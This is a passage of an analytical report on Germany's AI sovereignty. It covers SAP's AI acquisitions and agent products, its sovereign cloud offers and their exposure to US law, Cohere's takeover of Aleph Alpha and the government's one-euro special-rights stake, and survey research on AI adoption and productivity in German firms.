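SAP then bought Freiburg-based Prior Labs in a deal that closed in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots*, puts SAP's total commitment at more than a billion euros. In September, SAP began offering customers the latest version, TabPFN-3.5 (SAP, 2026). SAP's own next model, SAP-RPT-2.0, announced in October, is meant to spot unusual entries and work across several tables at once. Working across tables matters for the invoice because a company keeps orders, deliveries and payments in separate tables. SAP also plans to run the model on the International Space Station in 2027. Bown (2026), in *From Orbit to Enterprise* on SAP's own news site, already calls this a "validation", although the model has not flown yet.

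Spending a billion euros on a model developer seems at odds with Klein's claim that models are interchangeable. The claim is plausible for language models, where many suppliers compete. Far fewer suppliers offer models for tables, and SAP evidently wants to own what it depends on. In this field Germany has a domestically built, German-owned model, which Aleph Alpha's supporters want for language. The table model is a much narrower product, and SAP can sell it to its existing customers.

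### Customer results and announcements

SAP presented its current range at two conferences in October 2026, SAP Connect in Las Vegas and TechEd in Berlin. It was only beginning to roll out Joule Work to customers at the start of the month, but Herzig said that Joule Work and the platform beneath it were generally available by the end. SAP counted more than 200 agents on 7 October. *SAP TechEd in 2026* (MacDonald, 2026) gives a figure of 300 three weeks later, but that includes agents from partners.

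What customers said about using them was more modest:

| Company | Use | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen | Early use of Joule Work | Data that took up to an hour to find now take seconds |
| PwC | Billing assistant | Helps to find possible errors earlier; no figures |
| Novartis | Sourcing assistant | Has recently started a pilot |
| Nestlé | Assistant for collecting payments | Described what it can do; no results |
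| Bosch Digital | Tests of Joule Work and the first agents | Positive first feedback; daily use is the next step |
| Morgan Foods | Preparing its systems for agents | No results from agents yet |

Reinhausen's result is the best here because the customer is named and compares before with after. But it concerns looking up information, which is the easiest job for an assistant and the one where a mistake does the least harm. PwC's billing assistant is the example closest to the disputed invoice, but PwC is an SAP partner that earns money from such projects.

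SAP reports productivity gains of 20 per cent in its own finance, human resources and purchasing departments, where it has rolled out Joule Work to all staff. It did not explain how it measured them. Other figures from the conferences describe what a product can do. One assistant, for example, "can" shorten the closing of the books by up to 68 per cent, but an "up to" figure may come from a single favourable case. Some products, including a central gateway for monitoring and controlling a company's AI traffic, were still to come in late October.

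More than 150 customers took part in the early-adopter programme, a reasonable start for new business software but far too few to show that agents improve on what German firms already have.

### The sovereign offers

SAP sells several arrangements as sovereign, and they differ considerably in who controls what. It has pledged about $22 billion over several years for its sovereign cloud, according to Cloud Wars. Klein's objection to spending on data centres is therefore mainly an objection to governments doing it.

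SAP's own European cloud runs largely on open-source software in data centres within the European Union. Customers with stricter needs can have SAP run the equipment on their own premises. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, is for German public bodies that want Microsoft's office programs and cloud services without having Microsoft operate them. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", which would add OpenAI's models to Delos for civil servants and researchers. They planned to start in 2026, and SAP intended to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips.

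The fourth offer is a planned partnership between France, Germany, SAP and Mistral. The two governments announced the plan in November 2025, and the German digital ministry (BMDS) describes it in its release *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025). The partners want to build an ERP system with AI for public administration that would classify invoices, support audits, draft texts for officials and help citizens with forms. A board under ministers from both countries would steer the work, and administrations would introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030.

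The parties were to sign a binding framework agreement on governance, scope and money by mid-2026. It is unclear whether they did. The November announcement by itself does not commit either government to buying anything.

| Offer | Owner of the model | Owner of the cloud software | Data centre | Operating company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP's European cloud | Depends on the customer's choice | SAP, with open-source components | SAP's sites in the EU, or the customer's own | SAP |
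| Delos Cloud | Depends on the service | Microsoft | In Germany, under Delos's control | Delos, owned by SAP |
| OpenAI for Germany | OpenAI | Microsoft | In Germany, under Delos's control | Delos, owned by SAP |
| Franco-German plan | Mistral | SAP for the ERP system; the rest is open | Not fixed in the announcement | Not fixed in the announcement |

OpenAI for Germany has a German operator and German data centres, but its model and cloud software are American. More of the Franco-German plan's components are European, but far fewer of them exist.

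### Exposure to the United States

Critics object that a German operator cannot make American technology independent of the American government. This covers three separate risks.

The CLOUD Act could give American authorities access to some customer data. Delos is designed so that Microsoft does not run the service and has no routine access to customers' files, so an order served on Microsoft should not yield most of them. But SAP has a large American business and a listing in New York, so an American court could try to make SAP itself hand over data. SAP could resist the order by citing European law, but it would then risk penalties in one of its most important markets.

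Even good data protection does not protect against export controls. The US government could forbid an American company to supply a model, a chip or a software licence. A model already running in Germany may keep working, but Delos would have no legal right to OpenAI's next version and perhaps none to the current one.

A halt in updates would be less disruptive at first, because Delos could keep running its existing copy of Microsoft's software. Within weeks or months, however, security researchers would publish new flaws, and Delos would lack the patches. For a tax authority, this might be as bad as a shutdown.

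SAP replies that the alternative is isolation, which would deprive Europe of the best technology. In Axios' *Why data sovereignty matters more in the age of AI*, a sponsored interview, SAP board member Thomas Saueressig divides sovereignty into data, operations, technology and law, the same four dimensions Klein uses. A customer can then choose more protection where it needs it, putting a defence ministry's files on SAP's own cloud and a museum's website on Amazon's.

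This reply is sensible for language models. If OpenAI became unavailable, an agency could move many of its tasks to Mistral or to an open-weight model such as Kolibri, with some loss of quality. The reply is much weaker for the cloud layer, because an administration that has built hundreds of applications on Microsoft's software cannot rebuild them in a few weeks. SAP's own timetable shows how slow such moves are. France requires a security qualification called SecNumCloud for hosting its most sensitive public data, partly to shield that data from foreign law. SAP's full range will not be available in qualified hosting before 2029, according to LeMagIT's *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026).

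### What agents do to SAP's own business

Klein's argument also depends on application makers keeping their place between the customer and the model. SAP's shares fell below 130 euros in July 2026, largely because investors feared that AI agents would replace conventional business software. In an August interview reported by Pforzheimer Zeitung's *SAP-Chef zu KI-Transformation* (2026), Klein said SAP would have a problem if its AI did not understand business processes better than an agent built with Anthropic. SAP buys from Anthropic and has invested in it, but Anthropic could also replace part of what SAP sells.

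The damage could start with pricing. Software companies have often charged per user. If agents allow 60 people to do the work of an accounts department with 100 users, and the price per user stays the same, the software company loses 40 per cent of its revenue from that department. It can charge for the agents instead, but the customer bought them to save money, and the software company has to pay for computing or a language model each time an agent acts. SAP is still working out the terms. Selected customers can run agents they built in Joule Studio free of charge until the end of December 2026.

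Customers could also build more of their own software. Sebastian Steinhäuser, SAP's chief operating officer, argues in Bilanz's *Die KI-Eigenbau-Falle* (2026) that a large supplier's standard product is often safer than something a company puts together quickly. This is convincing for payroll and tax, where the law keeps changing and somebody has to maintain the program for decades, but small tools on top of the ERP system are easier to replace. About 80 per cent of SAP's customers are small and medium-sized firms, few of which have the staff to maintain an accounting system.

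SAP's results look good so far. In the third quarter of 2026 revenue rose by 13 per cent to 10.3 billion euros, its first quarter above ten billion, and adjusted operating profit rose by 18 per cent to just over three billion, according to trend.at's *SAP wächst stark im Cloudbestand und wird optimistischer* (2026). Cloud revenue grew by 26 per cent. SAP expects 24.1 billion euros in revenue from existing cloud subscriptions over the next twelve months, 28 per cent more than it expected a year earlier. By late October the shares had recovered by more than half from their July low.

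Some of this growth was one-off. Several customers had overcome financial difficulties, so SAP could book revenue from earlier quarters. *欧洲最大软件公司SAP三季度营收首破100亿欧元，云积压订单增长28%再新高* (鲍, 2026) reports that the newly bought companies Reltio, Dremio and Prior Labs together added 49 million euros in revenue. That is only about 4 per cent of the increase in SAP's total revenue, and the three purchases reduced operating profit by 59 million euros.

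The figures will also be slow to show the effect of agents. SAP's cloud revenue rises when an existing customer moves from its own servers to a subscription, whether or not it uses AI. Subscriptions usually run for several years, so a company that needs fewer users in 2026 may not cut them until it renews. Klein says in SAP's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results* that AI was part of two thirds of cloud orders in the last quarter of 2025. This shows that SAP includes AI in most large deals, but not how much customers pay for it or how often they use it.

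SAP's staff may feel the change sooner. A restructuring programme that began in 2024 affected about 10,000 jobs, partly through retraining and voluntary departures. On 3 December 2026, Industriemagazin's *SAP im Umbruch* reported that up to 15,000 jobs could now go, roughly one in eight of SAP's 112,000 or so employees. SAP's business is growing, which makes it easier to move people into new work.

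Cuts on that scale would still be awkward for a chief executive who says that sovereignty depends on talent. Many of the people who know in detail how German companies buy, produce and keep their accounts work for SAP, and Klein believes the American model developers lack this knowledge. If those who leave join or found companies near Walldorf, the region could gain more of the spin-offs it has been missing, but they could just as easily go to Anthropic.

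## Two points in dispute: foreign ownership and the use of AI by firms

Cohere's agreement with Aleph Alpha is a good test of whether a German model developer needs German owners, because ownership is the main thing that changes. The researchers, the public customers and the Heidelberg office are all supposed to stay.

### What the two companies agreed

The Canadian and German governments had begun to cooperate on AI before the companies did. They announced a Digital Alliance in December 2025 and a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The aim was to work together on AI security and computing capacity and to depend less on others for strategic technology. The technology alliance is an understanding between states and gives neither government a say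 in how Cohere is run.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha presented their plan in Berlin on 24 April 2026. They called it joining forces, but Cohere's finance chief, François Chadwick, told Mukherjee and Ersen (2026), "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere." Their article reported the deal as a purchase at an undisclosed price. According to press reports, Cohere's shareholders would own about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent.

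The Schwarz Group, already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised 500 million euros in "structured financing" for Cohere's next funding round. That term can cover loans or shares with special conditions, so the sum doesn't correspond directly to an ownership stake. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) names STACKIT, the group's own cloud service, as the technical backbone of the venture. According to heise online's *AI Collaboration*, the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz. The group stands to gain as both an investor and a cloud provider, and some of its money may return as computing fees.

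Cohere wanted access to the European market. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, also pointed to Aleph Alpha's experience with small language models and European languages.

The companies signed a binding agreement on 16 September. The combined business will be called Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. It will keep Heidelberg as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer is to become chief operating officer. Samuel Weinbach, Aleph Alpha's co-founder, is to be chief research officer of the whole company, according to Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. His post is probably the most valuable part of the deal for anyone worried about German expertise, because he will also have a say in what the Canadian researchers work on.

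The deal does not appear to have closed. Cohere said in September that it still needed final regulatory approvals, and Riehl reported that the deal was due to close later in the year. Some later news reports call Cohere a "Canadian-German" company, as if the companies had already combined, but they mention neither an approval nor a closing. Scheer and Weinbach take up their new posts only when the deal closes.

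### What a tenth of the company is worth

Riehl reports that the *Financial Times* valued the combined company at about 20 billion dollars in April. A tenth of that, two billion dollars, is a good price for a company whose own valuation had stalled. But Aleph Alpha's owners would receive it in Cohere shares, which they may not be able to sell for some time and which could fall.

Cohere has since announced a larger funding round, led by the Schwarz Group. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) gives a target of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars and a valuation of 35.7 billion, or about 23.9 billion euros. New shares dilute the old ones. If Cohere raises the full amount, and the valuation includes both the new money and Aleph Alpha, the new investors will own

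7 ÷ 35.7 ≈ 19.6%

and everyone else's share will shrink by about a fifth.

| | April plan | October round, if fully raised |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the combined company | $20 billion | C$35.7 billion (€23.9 billion) |
| Share held by Aleph Alpha's former owners | 10% | about 8% |
| Value of that share | $2 billion | about C$2.9 billion (€1.9 billion) |

Aleph Alpha's former owners and all the new investors together would hold about 28 per cent of the company. The German share must be smaller, because the Canadian government and Nvidia are also investing in the round and Aleph Alpha's investors include the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. SAP's earlier investment in Cohere adds to the German share, but German shareholders would still be far from a majority. Some shares may carry extra votes, which would change who controls the company.

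The size of Schwarz's investment is not public. The news agency dpa first wrote that the group was investing "billions", then changed its headline to say on a large scale because nobody had disclosed the individual amounts, according to the version on BÖRSE ONLINE. The round may not be complete either. In the same report, dpa calls it closed, but Cohere (2026) says in the headline of its announcement that it is "targeting" seven billion.

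### The federal government's one euro

On 26 November 2026 the digital ministry confirmed a report in *Der Spiegel* that the federal government intends to buy a stake in Cohere for one euro. The finance ministry has approved the purchase. According to *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (Knauth, 2026), the stake comes with far-reaching special rights, and the government is considering a larger stake.

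Governments use such special-rights shares to keep some control over a company without paying for much of it. The share might let a government veto a sale, stop the company from moving its headquarters or appoint a member of the board. One euro buys practically no votes in a company worth more than 20 billion, so the government's influence depends on the terms in the documents attached to the share.

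A ministry spokesman spoke of "concrete governance guarantees" to protect digital sovereignty, but the public knows very little about them. Cohere undertakes to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and development, and investment in the country. The ministry's statement gives no job numbers, sums or dates for these aims, and it does not mention a veto or a seat on the board. Cohere had already promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" in September, but its summary did not list them either.

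Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Germany could enforce its rights. If the contract required Cohere, for example, to keep 150 research posts in Heidelberg until 2031 and pay a penalty for each one it cut, a court could count the posts. If it says only that Cohere will "secure" research in Germany, the company could close half the laboratory and argue that it had complied. Enforcement would also depend on which country's courts had jurisdiction and whether the rights survived a sale of the company. A stock market listing, which observers quoted by dpa expect, would make that last point more pressing by bringing in many new shareholders.

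European law can also restrict a government's special rights in a company. In 2007 the European Court of Justice struck down parts of the law that gave public authorities special influence over Volkswagen, because they could deter investors from other countries. Rights that Cohere grants by contract may be easier to defend than rights set by statute, but the government would need to show why it needs them.

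Berlin's best way to influence Cohere may be through its orders. The government plans to be an anchor customer, and it can threaten to buy elsewhere without going to court. Canada can do the same. Its digital minister said in April, "We take care of our champions," by which he meant government contracts, among other things. Canada is also investing in the funding round, though it hasn't said how much. If Cohere ever has to choose between cutting researchers in Toronto and in Heidelberg, both governments will remind it of its promises, and on present terms Canada will have more money at stake.

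### A champion or a sale

Gomez calls the combined company "a Canadian-German champion at the frontier". When asked, Weinbach said it could rival OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this was why the companies had joined forces. The argument for this view is mainly about size. Aleph Alpha had already given up competing with the largest models. As part of Cohere, its researchers get more colleagues, more computing power and customers outside Germany. Riehl counts Cohere and France's Mistral as the only leading AI developers based outside the United States and China.

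Seven billion Canadian dollars would still leave Cohere far smaller than the companies it wants to rival. Mistral raised three billion euros in September at a valuation of 21 billion, so Cohere is roughly Mistral's size. Cohere can more realistically aim to be large enough to survive than to lead the field, and that may be enough for German ministries.

The investment newsletter *Aleph Alpha & Cohere* disagrees and describes the deal as the quiet sale of Germany's AI hope. It complains that politicians call the deal a "merger" because that sounds like a new start, while "takeover" sounds like surrender. It argues that investors should look at ownership, control and where the money goes, and that very little of this stays on the German side.

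The newsletter is right about ownership. dpa also calls the deal a takeover in practice, and the shareholdings support that description. But the argument compares the deal with an independent, well-funded Aleph Alpha, which no longer existed. The company had cut jobs and lost its founder. Its German owners were free to sell and thought a sale was better business, so German ownership did not keep the developer German. Only someone with both the right and the wish to block a sale could have prevented it, and the government welcomed this one instead.

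The two views also concern different periods. In the first year or two the sale may do no harm, since German users keep their copies of Kolibri, and Cohere lets customers run its software on their own machines. Schwarz Digits plans to build Cohere's models into STACKIT, which would let a ministry use a Canadian-owned model on a German-owned cloud. Christian Müller, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, describes sovereignty as freedom of choice, systems that work together and holding the keys to one's own data, which is close to Christian Klein's definition at SAP.

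The risk is that, for later models, the large training runs and the people who know how to do them could move to Toronto, while Heidelberg remains a research centre in name. That would be a loss for supporters of a German developer, and the published promises are vague enough that it could happen without breaking them.

The German government evidently does not consider German ownership essential. BMDS, France and SAP have announced plans for a public administration system that relies on Mistral, another foreign company. Having two foreign-owned developers would give the government some protection if either raised its prices or neglected the German language, but the government could not prevent either from leaving.

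### How many firms use AI

SAP's supporters would say that too few German firms use AI well, and that this is a larger problem than who owns Aleph Alpha. ZEW in Mannheim has studied firms' use of AI for longer than most. Its main source is the Mannheim Innovation Panel, an annual survey that has asked firms about new products and processes since 1993. The survey covers firms with at least five employees, in manufacturing and a range of services, and supplies the German data for the European Union's innovation survey. ZEW draws the sample by firm size and industry so that it can estimate figures for the whole business sector.

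In *Artificial intelligence and industrial innovation*, Rammer, Fernández and Czarnitzki (2022) found from the 2019 survey that only 5.8 per cent of firms used AI. This was three years before ChatGPT, when companies usually used AI for tasks such as recognising faults in photographs of parts or forecasting demand.

Use of AI has grown quickly since then. The Federal Statistical Office found that 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, up from 12 per cent a year earlier. In mid-2025 the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, put the share at 40.9 per cent, up from 27 per cent in 2024. These surveys covered different firms and used different questions, so their levels are not comparable, but within each the share rose by at least half in a year. All of these surveys predate the agents that SAP presented in October 2026.

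Size makes a large difference. These are the Federal Statistical Office's figures for 2024:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 17% |
| 50 to 249 | 28% |
| 250 or more | 48% |

Large firms can spread the cost of an AI specialist over many more staff and are more likely to have well-organized data. A joinery with 15 employees has neither advantage, and buying a better language model wouldn't change that.

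In the same survey, 71 per cent of firms that had considered AI but decided against it said they lacked the knowledge, 58 per cent were unsure of the legal consequences and 53 per cent worried about data protection. The lack of knowledge supports SAP's emphasis on talent. The legal and data protection concerns lend more support to Aleph Alpha, which has always sold its models as compliant with European law and suitable for a customer's own servers. However, a firm worried about data protection could also run a foreign open-weight model on its own servers.

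### Whether AI makes firms more productive

Rammer and colleagues linked AI to about 16 billion euros in annual sales of products that were new to the world, or 18 per cent of all such sales by German firms. They also linked it to about 6 per cent of the business sector's cost savings from better processes. Firms did better if they had used AI for several years and applied different methods in different parts of the business. This suggests that firms gain more from learning over time where to use AI than from buying one tool.

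The same researchers then looked at productivity, meaning how much a firm produces from given amounts of labour, capital and materials. The trouble is that well-run firms are likely to adopt AI early, and they would be more productive without it. Take two invented machine builders, of which only A starts to use AI:

| Revenue per employee | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adopts AI) | €210,000 | €220,000 | +€10,000 |
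| B (does not) | €195,000 | €200,000 | +€5,000 |

Afterwards A is ahead by 20,000 euros per employee, but it was already 15,000 ahead beforehand. If A would otherwise have grown as B did, AI accounts for only 5,000 of the gap, though an AI salesman might credit the software with all 20,000. Even 5,000 may be too much, since A might have hired a better production manager in the same year.

Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity*, dealt with this in several ways. They compared firms at one point in time, allowing for differences in the resources the firms used, and used panel data to follow the same firms over several years. They also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but has no other effect on its productivity. Suppose, for example, that a college starts an AI course,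 and nearby firms adopt AI sooner because they can hire its graduates. If these firms then become more productive than similar ones elsewhere, AI is the likely reason. The comparison fails if the graduates raise productivity simply by being better engineers, and nobody can fully rule this out from the data.

The paper found a positive, statistically significant link with productivity, both for whether a firm used AI and for how intensively it did so. It rightly calls these findings "associations". The evidence makes it more likely that AI raises productivity, but it comes from a small group of early users and from older kinds of AI. A firm that adopts a chatbot in 2026 because its competitors have one may gain much less, or much more with newer models.

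These studies lend some support to SAP's view. They suggest that firms gain from using AI broadly and from experience with it, and training, clear rules and ready-made applications could reduce most of the obstacles that firms name. But the studies did not test SAP's products, and firms could gain the same experience with other products.

ZEW's survey results are awkward for the claim that Germany needs its own language model before its firms can benefit from AI. Aleph Alpha was founded in the year of the survey and had no major model until 2022, so the early users managed without a German model. Supporters of a German model can fairly answer that they never promised quick productivity gains, and that they are worried a foreign supplier might double its prices or have to stop serving Germany. The data can't show the harm this would do to firms that have experienced neither. A firm's productivity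 could rise every year because it relied more and more on an American model, until it lost access to that model.

Surveys could address the question more directly by asking firms which company supplies their main AI model, where it runs and how long they would need to replace it. German ownership would matter little to them if most could switch within a month, but a two-year switch would make Klein's case for simply choosing among suppliers look much weaker.
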